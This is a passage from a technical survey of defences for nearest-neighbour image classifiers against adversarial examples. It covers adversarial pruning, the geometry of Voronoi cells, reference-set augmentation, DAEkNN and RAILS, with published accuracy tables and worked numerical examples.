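A much larger $k$ solves the problem. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri show that if $k$ is of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the size of the reference set, kNN becomes robust wherever the *Bayes optimal classifier*, which always returns the more probable label, is robust. With so many neighbours, the share of each label is close to its expected value in every neighbourhood at once, so an attacker can't find one where the less probable label wins by chance.

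This $k$ is far too large for most image data. For two classes of 6,000 MNIST digits each, with 784 pixels, $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is about 9,400, ignoring constants. The neighbours would include at least 3,400 images of the wrong class, even if they included all 6,000 of the right class. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also consider such values too high for practical use and leave open whether a smaller $k$ would be enough.

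The two papers are compatible because their assumptions about the classes differ. Hagai and Weiss assume a gap between the classes, while Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's shrinking-radius result applies only in a region where both labels occur. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also show that kNN is robust well inside a region where only one label occurs.

The usual definition of an adversarial example supports the assumption of a gap between classes. If every picture within $\epsilon$ of a real cat picture still shows a cat, and the same holds for dogs, then no cat picture can be within $2\epsilon$ of a dog picture, because the picture halfway between them would have to show both. In practice, however, label errors in the reference set can have the same effect as overlap between the classes. If a random 1% of the reference images have the wrong label, each neighbourhood contains both labels, and an attacker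 can find more wrong neighbours as the reference set grows.

### Pruning the reference set

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) defines the gap between classes precisely. Two classes are *r-separated* if every possible input of one class is more than $2r$ from every possible input of the other. An attacker who can move each input by at most $r$ then can't move inputs from different classes to the same point, so a perfectly robust classifier exists.

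They measure success by *astuteness*, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. For r-separated classes, they prove that the astuteness of kNN at any perturbation size below $r$ approaches 100% as the clean reference set grows. This holds even for $k=1$, and for any $k$ that grows more slowly than the reference set.

When the stored examples are not separated, a defender can remove some of them. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues propose *adversarial pruning*, which keeps the largest subset of the reference set in which examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. The defender then runs 1-NN on this subset as usual.

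Suppose the reference set has A points at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and B points at 0.5, 3 and 3.4. With $r=0.5$, points with different labels must be at least 1 apart. The B point at 0.5 is too close to all three A points, so pruning removes it and keeps the other five. Before pruning, a push of just over 0.05 changed the prediction for an input at 0.4 from A to B. After pruning, the boundary is at 1.9, halfway between 0.8 and 3, so changing that prediction takes a push of more than 1.5.

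Yang and colleagues find the subset by building a graph in which each example is a node and an edge joins any two examples that have different labels and are too close together. They then look for the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no edges. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds this set efficiently. For three or more, finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary and still leaves the classes separated.

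Yang and colleagues also devised an exact attack on 1-NN, which makes the test of this defence unusually reliable. Each reference point has a *Voronoi cell*, the region of inputs that are closer to it than to any other reference point. For a given input, the attack finds the closest point in every cell whose label differs from the input's and picks the nearest of these, so no attack can succeed with a smaller perturbation. The table compares 1-NN before and after pruning with $r=0.3$. The perturbation is the average minimum $\ell_\infty$ change that alters a correct prediction, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues first compressed the images to 25 features, so on image data the attacker changes those features rather than pixels.

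| Task | Reference points | Clean accuracy | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 → 11,128 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 0.070 → 0.097 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 12,000 → 7,348 | 80.0% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.075 |
| Half-moons (two simulated crescents) | 2,000 → 1,144 | 92.0% → 84.0% | 0.058 → 0.161 |
| Fourclass (two features) | 662 → 453 | 100% → 75.0% | 0.090 → 0.278 |

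Removing clean reference points, without adding any, made the classifier more robust on all four tasks. The loss in clean accuracy depends on $r$. For the half-moons, $r=0.1$ already raised the perturbation to 0.151 while clean accuracy fell only to 91.5%. Increasing $r$ to 0.3 lowered accuracy by a further 7.5 points and added very little robustness. For T-shirts and shirts, $r=0.5$ left 6,000 of the 12,000 images, apparently all from one class.

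Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proposed a more cautious pruning rule in 2018. It looks at a larger group of neighbours around each example, about 157 for 2,000 half-moon points with their settings. The rule always keeps an example if its label agrees with more than 95% of its group and every example within $r$ passes the same test for the same label. It then keeps as many of the other examples as it can while ensuring that examples with different labels are more than $r$ apart, rather than $2r$. In the limit of a large reference set, 1-NN on the pruned set has a robustness radius close to $r$ where data is dense and the Bayes optimal classifier is confident and robust.

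But the Bayes optimal classifier can be vulnerable to attack. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which the more probable label alternates in stripes narrower than the attacker's budget. The Bayes optimal classifier switches labels from stripe to stripe, so an attacker can always change its output by pushing an input into the next stripe. Its astuteness is therefore zero, while a classifier that always returns the same label has an astuteness of 50%.

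Yang and colleagues therefore aim for the classifier with the highest possible astuteness at size $r$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that adversarial pruning followed by kNN approaches this optimum for any two-class distribution, at sizes just below $r$. The optimum may be low if the classes overlap heavily. Their theorem also doesn't specify how many examples a defender needs.

### Leaving the surface of the data

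If an attack moves images off the surface on which clean images lie, the transfer exponent is infinite, so clean reference points seem useless in the worst case. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several earlier papers that found adversarial examples off that surface.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) explains why 1-NN can cope with such an attack. When reference points cover the surface densely, their Voronoi cells are narrow along the surface and long in the directions away from it. An image moved straight off the surface therefore tends to stay in the same cell and keep its label.

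Pythagoras' theorem gives the reason for a flat surface. If an input lies at height $h$ above the point $p$ on the surface, its distance to a reference point $x_i$ on the surface satisfies

$$\|x-x_i\|^2=h^2+\|p-x_i\|^2$$

The term $h^2$ is the same for every reference point, so the height doesn't affect which one is nearest. In the earlier example, with A at 0 and B at 1, lifting the input at 0.3 to a height of 10 makes its distances to A and B 10.004 and 10.024. A is still nearest, and the attacker still has to push the input 0.2 sideways to change that. The margin theorem guarantees only 0.01 here, so it can greatly understate how safe an input is when it is off the surface.

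Both classes lie on one flat surface in this example. If they lie on separate surfaces, one of the directions away from the first leads towards the second. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem allows for this. Let $\tau$ be the smallest distance from the clean data to the *decision axis*, the set of points that are equally close to two classes. Suppose the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\tau$, and every point on each class's surface has a reference point of that class within distance $c$. An attacked input is then at most $\epsilon+c$ from a reference point of its own class and at least $2\tau-\epsilon$ from any other class. So 1-NN is right for every possible attack if

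$$c\le 2(\tau-\epsilon)$$

By comparison, an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only within distance $\tau$ of each training example needs $c\le\tau-\epsilon$, so its largest allowed distance is half that of the nearest-neighbour classifier. Halving the distance multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly $2^k$ for a surface with $k$ dimensions. For two parallel flat surfaces with ten dimensions each, a distance of 2 apart, and a budget of 0.5, a tighter calculation shows that adversarial training needs about 135 times as many examples.

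The difference arises because balls around the training examples miss most of the space that an attacker can reach. Suppose one class occupies a flat square with sides of $10\epsilon$ in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the training set has 1,000 examples on it. On a regular grid, neighbouring examples would be about $0.3\epsilon$ apart. Even so, by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound, balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the examples cover at most 2% of the volume within $\epsilon$ of the square. In so many dimensions, nearly all of that volume is almost $\epsilon$ away from the square, and a point there is within $\epsilon$ of an example only if it is almost directly above that example. The examples' Voronoi cells cover the whole space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell later trained networks on perturbations within each example's cell rather than within a ball, in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi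 Constraints* (2019).

The number of clean examples that 1-NN needs depends on the dimension of the surface, not the number of pixels, but it can still be unrealistically large. If the two ten-dimensional surfaces are each ten units wide in every direction, a sufficiently dense regular grid has about 30 billion points per class.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a related limit for two classes that lie on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with a clear gap between them. The proof links any classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs to the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point. Even a low error rate means that most inputs are close to a misclassified point. If this carries over to real images, a clean reference set that is too sparse for good clean accuracy will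 probably also be too sparse for robustness.

### When distance from the references does harm

A coverage gap therefore need not cause errors. 1-NN is wrong only when $d_{\text{other}}$ is smaller than $d_{\text{own}}$. A perturbation that moves an input far from all reference points increases both distances, but it causes an error only if it reverses their order.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, attacked A inputs near (0.9, 0.5) are 0.51 from the clean B inputs around (1, 0), so 1-NN misclassifies them. If the attack had moved them to (0.1, 0.5) instead, they would be 0.51 from the clean A inputs around (0, 0), and 1-NN would classify them correctly. The gap is the same size in both cases, so explaining the error also requires knowing the direction of the attack.

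How a classifier labels an empty region also matters. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compare 1-NN with a histogram classifier, which divides the space into cells and takes a vote within each. One class lies between 0 and 0.25 and the other between 0.5 and 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 contains no training examples, so the histogram gives it a default label, here the second class. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push inputs between 0.15 and 0.25 into the empty cell, which makes 20% of all inputs vulnerable if the classes are equally common. With the same data, 1-NN puts the boundary near 0.375, beyond the attacker's reach. On simulated half-moons without noise, the astuteness of 1-NN approached 100% as the training set grew, while the histogram's settled at about 50%.

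All these guarantees use distances in the space where the attacker's budget applies. A DkNN instead searches for neighbours among a layer's representations, and the layer may magnify the perturbation. If a layer never increases a distance by more than a factor $L$, the margin theorem guarantees safety only for perturbations of size up to $m/(2L)$, with $m$ measured at that layer.

In the earlier example of the six and the five, the layer magnifies the direction that identifies the digit by a factor of 20, so $L$ is 20. For an exact copy of the six, the theorem guarantees safety up to 5.0 for 1-NN on pixels but only up to 0.25 for 1-NN at the layer, where a push of just over 0.26 along that direction changes the label. With a budget of 0.5, the two clean pictures are therefore enough on pixels but not at the layer.

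## Does adding adversarial examples to the reference set help?

Adding adversarial examples to the reference set has helped only a little, and in some experiments it did harm. With 1-NN on raw features, it usually made the classifier easier to fool. In DAEkNN, which searches for neighbours inside an adversarially trained network, the added examples raised adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.66% to 50.48%. Most of DAEkNN's advantage over a DkNN seems to come from training the network adversarially.

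### Attacked copies of every training point

In 2018, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested the idea directly on the input features. They generated an adversarial example for every training point and added it to the reference set with the original point's label. They called 1-NN on this doubled set ATNN. Its added examples come from the same attack used to test it. A variant called ATNN-all includes examples from every attack in the experiment. They compared both with ordinary 1-NN and with 1-NN on a pruned set, which excluded points close to points of the other class.

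They used three tasks with two classes each:

- Halfmoon consists of two simulated crescents, with 2,000 training points.
- The MNIST task is to tell 1 from 7, with 1,000 training images of each digit.
- Abalone asks whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years, given seven physical measurements and 500 training examples.

Their direct attack moves an input in a straight line towards the nearest reference point with a different label. Another attack replaces the vote with a smooth average of all the reference labels, weighted towards closer points, and applies the fast gradient sign method to that average. Both attacks use the defended classifier's reference set, including any added copies.

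The copies could be too weak or too strong to be useful, so Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tuned the size of the perturbations on separate validation data, choosing the size that gave the highest accuracy against the strongest attack in the experiment. They tuned the pruning distance the same way, so the comparison was fair to augmentation.

On Halfmoon and Abalone, 1-NN on the pruned set was more accurate than ordinary 1-NN, ATNN and ATNN-all at every perturbation size. On MNIST, it was slightly less accurate than the others under small perturbations and more accurate under large ones. The large perturbations matter less, because at a Euclidean length of 3 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) even people struggle to identify the digit. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri plot the accuracies but don't discuss how ATNN compares with ordinary 1-NN. Yang and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that adversarial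 training is ineffective for 1-NN.

Pruning lowers accuracy on clean digits, which augmentation seems to avoid. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also simulated an attacker who can't see the classifier and trains a substitute on its answers. On clean test digits, one substitute for ATNN was 98.9% accurate and agreed with ATNN on 99.3% of images, so ATNN's accuracy was between 98.2% and 99.6%. The figures for ordinary 1-NN were the same. The corresponding substitute for the pruned classifier was 95.4% accurate and agreed with it on 97.6% of images, so the pruned classifier's accuracy was at most 97.8%. This lower accuracy would explain why the pruned classifier did slightly worse under small perturbations.

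Adversarial examples from a neural-network substitute were less effective against all these classifiers than those from a nearest-neighbour-like substitute. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri explain this with the example of a pixel that is dark in nearly all ones and sevens. Brightening it moves the image further from both classes and may leave its nearest neighbour unchanged. The change increases the image's distance to the reference set, as expected from the covariate-shift argument, but a clean reference set can still give the right label.

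### Augmentation against pruning

Yang and colleagues compared augmentation and pruning on nine tasks. For augmentation, they attacked each training point once and added the resulting adversarial examples, which differed from the originals by at most 0.3 in any feature, where features ranged from 0 to 1. For pruning, they used the same value, $r=0.3$. They then measured the average perturbation needed to change a correct prediction and divided it by the average for the undefended classifier. A score above 1 means the defence made the classifier more robust.

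| Task | 1-NN, augmented | 1-NN, pruned | 3-NN, augmented | 3-NN, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.64 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Breast cancer | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| Forest cover | 0.61 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 3.31 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 0.87 | 2.97 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Dress or sandal | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 0.89 | 3.09 |
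| Half-moons | 1.05 | 2.78 | 0.93 | 1.92 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.13 |

Augmentation made 1-NN and 3-NN each less robust on eight of the nine tasks, while pruning made both more robust on all nine. On the forest cover data, for example, fooling the undefended 1-NN took an average perturbation of 0.066. Judging by the scores, it took about 0.040 after augmentation and 0.289 after pruning. The more cautious pruning rule proposed earlier by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also beat augmentation on every task, with scores from 1.05 to 4.69.

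Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 72.5% to 68.5% on forest cover and from 69.5% to 66.0% on diabetes. Yang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the augmented classifiers, so their results don't show whether augmentation would have lowered it less.

The same kind of augmentation worked better for decision trees, which classify an input by comparing its features with a series of thresholds. It made them more robust on six of the nine tasks, with a highest score of 2.36. This may be because 1-NN gives every reference point its own region, however isolated the point is, whereas Yang and colleagues limited their trees to five successive comparisons, which forces the regions to be broad and cover many points.

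### Why the copies can cancel out

Suppose the reference set has one point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1, so 1-NN puts the boundary at 0.5. The defender then adds a copy of each point, moved 0.25 towards the other class, which puts a second A at 0.25 and a second B at 0.75. The boundary is now halfway between the copies, which is still 0.5, so the classifier labels every input as before.

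If the copies move 0.6 instead, the A copy lands at 0.6 and the B copy at 0.4. Along the line, the labels now run A, B, A, B, with boundaries at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A clean A input at 0.3 is 0.3 from the original A but only 0.1 from the B copy, so 1-NN labels it B, although it labelled this input correctly before the defender added the copies.

An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation tends to produce this interleaving. In the example, it moves the A point just past 0.5 and the B point just below 0.5. The boundary nearest the original A is then at about 0.25, so an attacker needs a perturbation only half as large to change its label, which would be a score of 0.5 in the table above. With many features, the copies of different points rarely line up this way, which may be why the measured scores fell less. On all nine tasks, the average perturbation that fooled the undefended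 1-NN was between 0.029 and 0.151, well below the limit of 0.3, so most of the added copies had probably crossed a boundary.

The margin theorem leads to a similar conclusion. It guarantees that a training point is safe against perturbations up to $g/2$, where $g$ is the distance to the closest reference point of another class. Adding adversarial copies from the point's own class can't raise this guarantee, but a copy from another class, moved by up to $\epsilon$, may lower it to $(g-\epsilon)/2$. Pruning raises the guarantee because it removes the closest points of other classes. But the guarantee is only a lower bound, so copies can still help when an attack moves an input into a coverage gap.

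### How DAEkNN works

DAEkNN changes both the network and the reference set of a DkNN. Ren Wang and colleagues first train a network adversarially, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for MNIST. They then run PGD against the trained network to produce one adversarial example for each training image. These examples keep the original labels and form a second reference set, the same size as the clean one.

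At each chosen layer $l$, the classifier finds the $K$ nearest neighbours of the test input in the clean set and, separately, the $K$ nearest in the adversarial set. Let $p^{\,l}_{b,c}$ and $p^{\,l}_{a,c}$ be the shares of these neighbours with label $c$, where $b$ stands for the clean ("benign") set and $a$ for the adversarial one. The prediction is

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}\Big[\omega_a^{\,l}\,p^{\,l}_{a,c}(x)+\omega_b^{\,l}\,p^{\,l}_{b,c}(x)\Big]$$

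The weights depend on how close the two groups of neighbours are. If $D_a$ is the distance from the input to its adversarial neighbours at that layer, and $D_b$ the distance to its clean neighbours, then

$$\omega_a=\frac{e^{D_b}}{e^{D_a}+e^{D_b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{D_a-D_b}},\qquad \omega_b=1-\omega_a$$

The closer group gets the larger weight. Wang and colleagues don't say how to turn $K$ distances into one number, though the average would be a natural choice.

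Suppose $K=5$ and there is one layer. The five clean neighbours, at a distance of 4, are all dogs. The five adversarial neighbours, at a distance of 3, are four cats and one dog. The adversarial weight is $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$ and the clean weight is 0.27. Cat scores $0.73\times0.8=0.58$ and dog scores $0.73\times0.2+0.27\times1=0.42$, so the classifier predicts cat. With equal weights, it would have predicted dog, by 0.6 to 0.4.

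DAEkNN always takes $K$ votes from each set, and the weights determine how much each group counts. When each group is unanimous at a layer, the closer group wins the vote there. In a search of one merged set, by contrast, all five neighbours could be adversarial if those were closest.

The weights depend on the difference between the distances, so two layers that rank the neighbours identically can still combine their votes very differently if the layers' numbers differ in scale. If every number in the example were ten times as large, the distances would be 30 and 40 and the adversarial weight would be 0.99995, leaving the clean neighbours with almost no influence. If every number were a tenth as large, the weight would be 0.52, and which group was closer would barely affect the vote.

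### How strong the added examples can be

Wang and colleagues call the PGD budget for the adversarial reference set the *hardening strength*. They warn that a larger value is not always better, because the representation of an added example must still contain information about its true class.

If the network is normally trained, adding strong adversarial examples can create label conflicts in the reference set. When adversarial dog images land among the clean cat images, a clean cat image may have five cat neighbours in the clean set and five dog neighbours at the same distance in the adversarial set, so the weights are equal and the vote is tied.

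An attacked image is more likely to stay near its own class in an adversarially trained network, so Wang and colleagues could add stronger examples. Their default hardening strength is 8 for CIFAR-10, the same as the test attack's budget, and 60 for MNIST, where the test budget is 80. They used only 2 for a normally trained network on CIFAR-10.

At a strength of 0, the second reference set is identical to the first, so the method reduces to a DkNN with clean references on the same network. Raising the strength from 0 to 8 on CIFAR-10 increased adversarial accuracy without much loss of standard accuracy.

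### The results from 2021

The test attack was again ten-step PGD. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used VGG16, an image classifier with five blocks of convolutional layers, and searched for nearest neighbours in the third and fourth blocks. They also ran two versions of DAEkNN on CIFAR-10, each without one of its two components.

| Data | Classifier | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
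| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 92.24% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained network | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN with adversarial references only | 85.96% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN with adversarial training only | 79.9% | 46.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | DAEkNN (both) | 78.44% | 50.48% |
| MNIST | Ordinary network | 99.06% | 0% |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained network | 98.4% | 62.28% |
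| MNIST | DkNN | 98.78% | 0.06% |
| MNIST | DAEkNN (both) | 97.9% | 68.26% |

DAEkNN had the highest adversarial accuracy on both data sets. On MNIST, it gained 5.98 points over the adversarially trained network and lost only 0.5 points of standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gained 18.86 points and lost 7.12. If all errors are equally serious, DAEkNN is better than the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 only when more than about 27% of inputs are attacked.

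The adversarially trained network is a rather weak baseline because its training budget was lower than the test budget (4 against 8 for CIFAR-10, and 60 against 80 for MNIST). On CIFAR-10, DAEkNN's added references use the full budget of 8, so they are stronger adversarial examples than those used to train the network. Training the network at 8 as well would have made the comparison fairer.

Wang and colleagues tested only one kind of attack. They leave other kinds, and reference sets that mix several attacks and strengths, to future work. ATNN-all had already combined adversarial examples from several attacks in 2018, though only on input features. A brief search found no independent replication of the 2021 results.

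### Clean references in a robust representation

With only clean references, adversarial training raised the DkNN's adversarial accuracy from 0.06% to 46.66%. The reference images and their labels were the same in both cases, and only the network that represented them changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean neighbours inevitably give misleading votes on attacked inputs.

Sitawarin and Wagner measured how adversarial training changes a representation. In the third convolutional layer of their MNIST network, it reduced the stretch, the factor by which the layer can magnify a small change, from 26.24 to 1.76. It also reduced the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a point, from 8.51 to 6.47. A lower dimension tends to go with tighter clusters. The network they trained explicitly to cluster each class had a similar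 dimension, 7.00, but a much larger stretch. Adversarial training seems to produce the clusters with much less magnification, so an attacked image is less likely to leave its own cluster.

Clean neighbours even outperformed the adversarially trained network's own output, by 46.66% to 31.62%. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, since PGD targeted the network's output and ignored the neighbour vote. Evidence from other experiments is mixed:

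- On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the vote itself. Fooling kNN on an adversarially trained network took an average perturbation of 2.30, but fooling that network alone took only 1.24, with almost the same clean accuracy.
- *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) replaced the final classifier of several robustly trained networks with a vote among 50 neighbours in the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and Tiny ImageNet, the vote and the original classifier had similar accuracy under attack.

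The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement. An attack on the network's output has to change the penultimate layer, because the output is computed directly from it. Wang and colleagues searched earlier blocks, where the same attack may have moved the representation less.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, showed how much the results depend on the strength of the attack. They improved their own attack by updating its list of relevant neighbours as the image changes and by starting some runs from images of the wrong class. The table gives the average Euclidean perturbation needed to fool each classifier, measured on 100 MNIST test digits.

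| Classifier | Network's training | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN, four layers | Ordinary | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, four layers | Adversarial | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| kNN on the last convolutional layer | Ordinary | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| kNN on the last convolutional layer | Adversarial | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a perturbation of 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained network alone, which had 96.47% clean accuracy. kNN on the last convolutional layer seemed more robust than this network under the earlier attack, but under the improved attack it was less robust, as were all the other kNN defences that Sitawarin and Wagner tested. The 15-point advantage of clean neighbours in the 2021 results might therefore shrink or disappear under an attack on the vote.

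However, a robust representation still helps against the improved attack. With only clean examples in the reference set, adversarial training raised the perturbation needed for the attack to succeed from 1.75 to 2.46 in one case and from 1.52 to 2.30 in the other. These results are for MNIST and Euclidean perturbations, so they support the general pattern in the CIFAR-10 experiment but not its exact figures.

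### What the added examples contribute

When the network was adversarially trained, the adversarial references raised adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.82 points and lowered standard accuracy by 1.46 points. By the same calculation as before, they reduce total errors only if more than about 28% of inputs are attacked.

The gain is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. Every accuracy Wang and colleagues report is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests they tested on 5,000 images. The 3.82-point gain would then be 191 images, nearly four times the standard error for two independent samples of that size. They report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the gain varies from one network to another.

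On a normally trained network, adversarial references raised adversarial accuracy by 13.04 points, from 0.06% to 13.1%. The other component alone raised it by 46.60 points. The full method gained 50.42 points, less than the 59.64-point sum of the separate gains, so each component contributes less when the other is already present.

The hardening strength also differs between the two comparisons, at 2 for the normally trained network and 8 for the adversarially trained one, so the experiment changes both the training method and the strength. On the adversarially trained network, adversarial accuracy rose as the strength increased from 0 to 8, so a strength of 2 presumably gives a gain of less than 3.82 points. If so, adversarial references of equal strength help more when the representation is fragile.

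But even there, 13.1% is barely above the 10% expected from random guessing. This may be partly because the adversarial references had strength 2 while the test attack had strength 8. In Kpotufe and Martinet's theory, the weaker examples come from another source distribution, not the target. Stronger references might match the attacked inputs better, but Wang and colleagues expected them to harm performance in a network that cannot tolerate large perturbations.

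Adding adversarial examples reduced standard accuracy on the normally trained network from 91.78% to 85.96%, which suggests that many of them lie close to clean inputs of other classes. If they had been far from all clean inputs, the clean neighbours would usually have been closer and received more weight, and most clean predictions would have stayed the same. This evidence is not conclusive, because at a layer with small distances the weights are nearly equal, and even distant examples can change the result of a close vote.

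The added reference examples may also be easier for the network than attacked test images. Adversarial training uses perturbed versions of the training images, and PGD creates the added references from those same images. An adversarially trained network has therefore trained on images similar to the references, but not on the attacked test images. Its internal representations of the references and the attacked test images may follow different distributions even when the attack and budget are identical.

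Every time DAEkNN makes a prediction, it computes distances that would help test the covariate-shift argument. If the added references work by covering a gap, attacked test images should be clearly closer to the adversarial set than to the clean one, and ordinary test images should not be. Wang and colleagues report neither these distances nor the weights computed from them. The distances would be more useful, because the weights are close to one half whenever a layer's distances are small, whether or not there is a gap.

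## What other ways are there to extend the reference set?

DAEkNN adds one adversarial copy of every training image before any test input arrives. Other defences generate new points for each input, store up to 50 billion natural images, or add examples of an attack after someone has reported it. Some related detectors store adversarial examples to recognise attacks rather than to classify inputs.

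### Breeding new points for each input

The Michigan group behind DAEkNN also built the Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System (RAILS). It takes clean training examples of every class and alters them over many rounds, to find out which class can get closest to the test input. The model for this is the immune system, which breeds cells that fit a new pathogen better and better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RAILS*, describe four steps:

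1. Sensing is an optional check that lets inputs through to the ordinary network if they look harmless.
2. Flocking finds the $K$ nearest training examples from each class separately, at each chosen layer. Every class therefore starts with the same number of candidates.
3. Affinity maturation copies these candidates with random changes until there are 100 per class, then breeds further generations within each class.
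4. Consensus pools the classes, keeps the 5% of candidates closest to the input and returns their most common label.

The first version of *RAILS* (2020) had five steps, with the enlargement of the population as one of them.

Breeding favours candidates that are already close. If $d_i$ is the distance between candidate $i$ and the input at the chosen layer, the chance that the candidate becomes a parent is

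$$P_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly distance counts. With $\tau=1$, a candidate at distance 2 is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one at distance 3. Each new example takes some of its pixels from one parent and the rest from another of the same class. (The published formula takes more from the more distant parent, which looks like a slip.) With a probability of 0.15, a mutation then adds noise, of between 13 and 38 units per pixel for MNIST. The offspring keeps its parents' label. With ten classes, the final population at a layer is 1,000, and the closest 50 vote.

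All this relies on Wang and colleagues' assumption about covariate shift, that an attacked input has moved only a little from its true class in input space, so offspring of that class can reach it more easily. In the earlier example of the six and the five, the attacked six lies 10 units from the reference six at the layer but only 2 from the reference five. If breeding can alter each reference picture by up to 0.5 in pixel space, the right change turns the reference six into an exact copy of the attacked image, at distance 0. The reference five differs from the attacked image by 10 pixel units of handwriting style, which the layer shrinks to a fifth, so a change of 0.5 only brings it from 2 to 1.9, and the vote becomes "six".

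A single random mutation will hardly ever be in the right direction in a real image with hundreds of pixels, so the method depends on selection over many generations (50 for MNIST and 10 for the other data).

The assumption is compatible with the argument for DAEkNN if the shift is small in pixels and large at deeper layers. Wang and colleagues do not measure the shift in either place. They also say that mutation handles covariate shift naturally, but they do not measure this either.

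The table lists standard accuracy, then adversarial accuracy under PGD with a budget of 60 for MNIST and 8 for the other datasets. The networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) are adversarially trained, and for these two datasets RAILS alters first-layer representations instead of pixels.

| Data | Network alone | DkNN | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16% / 1.01% | 97.99% / 71.05% | 97.95% / 76.67% |
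| House numbers | 94.55% / 1.66% | 93.18% / 35.7% | 90.62% / 48.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.26% / 32.57% | 86.63% / 41.69% | 82% / 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.57% / 23.7% | 62.92% / 32.96% | 61.03% / 41.35% |

On CIFAR-10, RAILS is 10.32 points more accurate than a DkNN under attack but 4.63 points less accurate on clean images, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 31% of inputs are adversarial. The DkNN's 71.05% accuracy under attack on MNIST is far above the 0.06% in the DAEkNN experiments, which used a larger attack budget and left out the first layer.

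PGD here targets the network. Wang and colleagues also tried an attack on the neighbour search, from *ASK* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.5% for RAILS and 37.8% for the DkNN. But it targets the clean neighbours from the flocking step, not the points that RAILS breeds from them.

### How much the bred points contribute

Any gain must come from the altered copies, not from starting with equal numbers of examples from each class. Pooling the ten nearest examples of every class and keeping the ten closest gives the same ten neighbours as an ordinary search.

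That gain was modest when Wang and colleagues searched one layer at a time. On MNIST with a budget of 60, RAILS raised adversarial accuracy from 85.54% to 88.83% when it searched pixels, from 81.01% to 84.18% at the first convolutional layer, and from 69.18% to 73.42% at the second. The DkNN's accuracy fell 16 points when the search moved from pixels to the second layer, about four times what RAILS gained at that layer.

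On CIFAR-10, with the third convolutional layer alone and 2,000 test images, adversarial accuracy was 59.2% with the maturation step and 55.65% without it. This 3.55-point gain is close to the 3.82 points DAEkNN gained from its adversarial references, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Searching the third layer alone was also more robust than searching the third and fourth together, where RAILS reached 52.01%, but it lowered standard accuracy, which ranged from 70% to 77% in the other experiments on that layer.

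RAILS can also save the closest 25% of its final population as *memory data*, which later searches include along with the training examples. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran RAILS on some MNIST test digits, added 3,000 memory points to the 60,000 training digits, and had a DkNN classify 1,000 other digits under attack. The DkNN's adversarial accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.6%, and its standard accuracy stayed at 98.5%.

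The improvement is 23 digits, from a reference set only 5% larger. Its cause is unclear because there was no comparison with 3,000 points of another kind, such as ordinary PGD examples.

### A billion natural photographs

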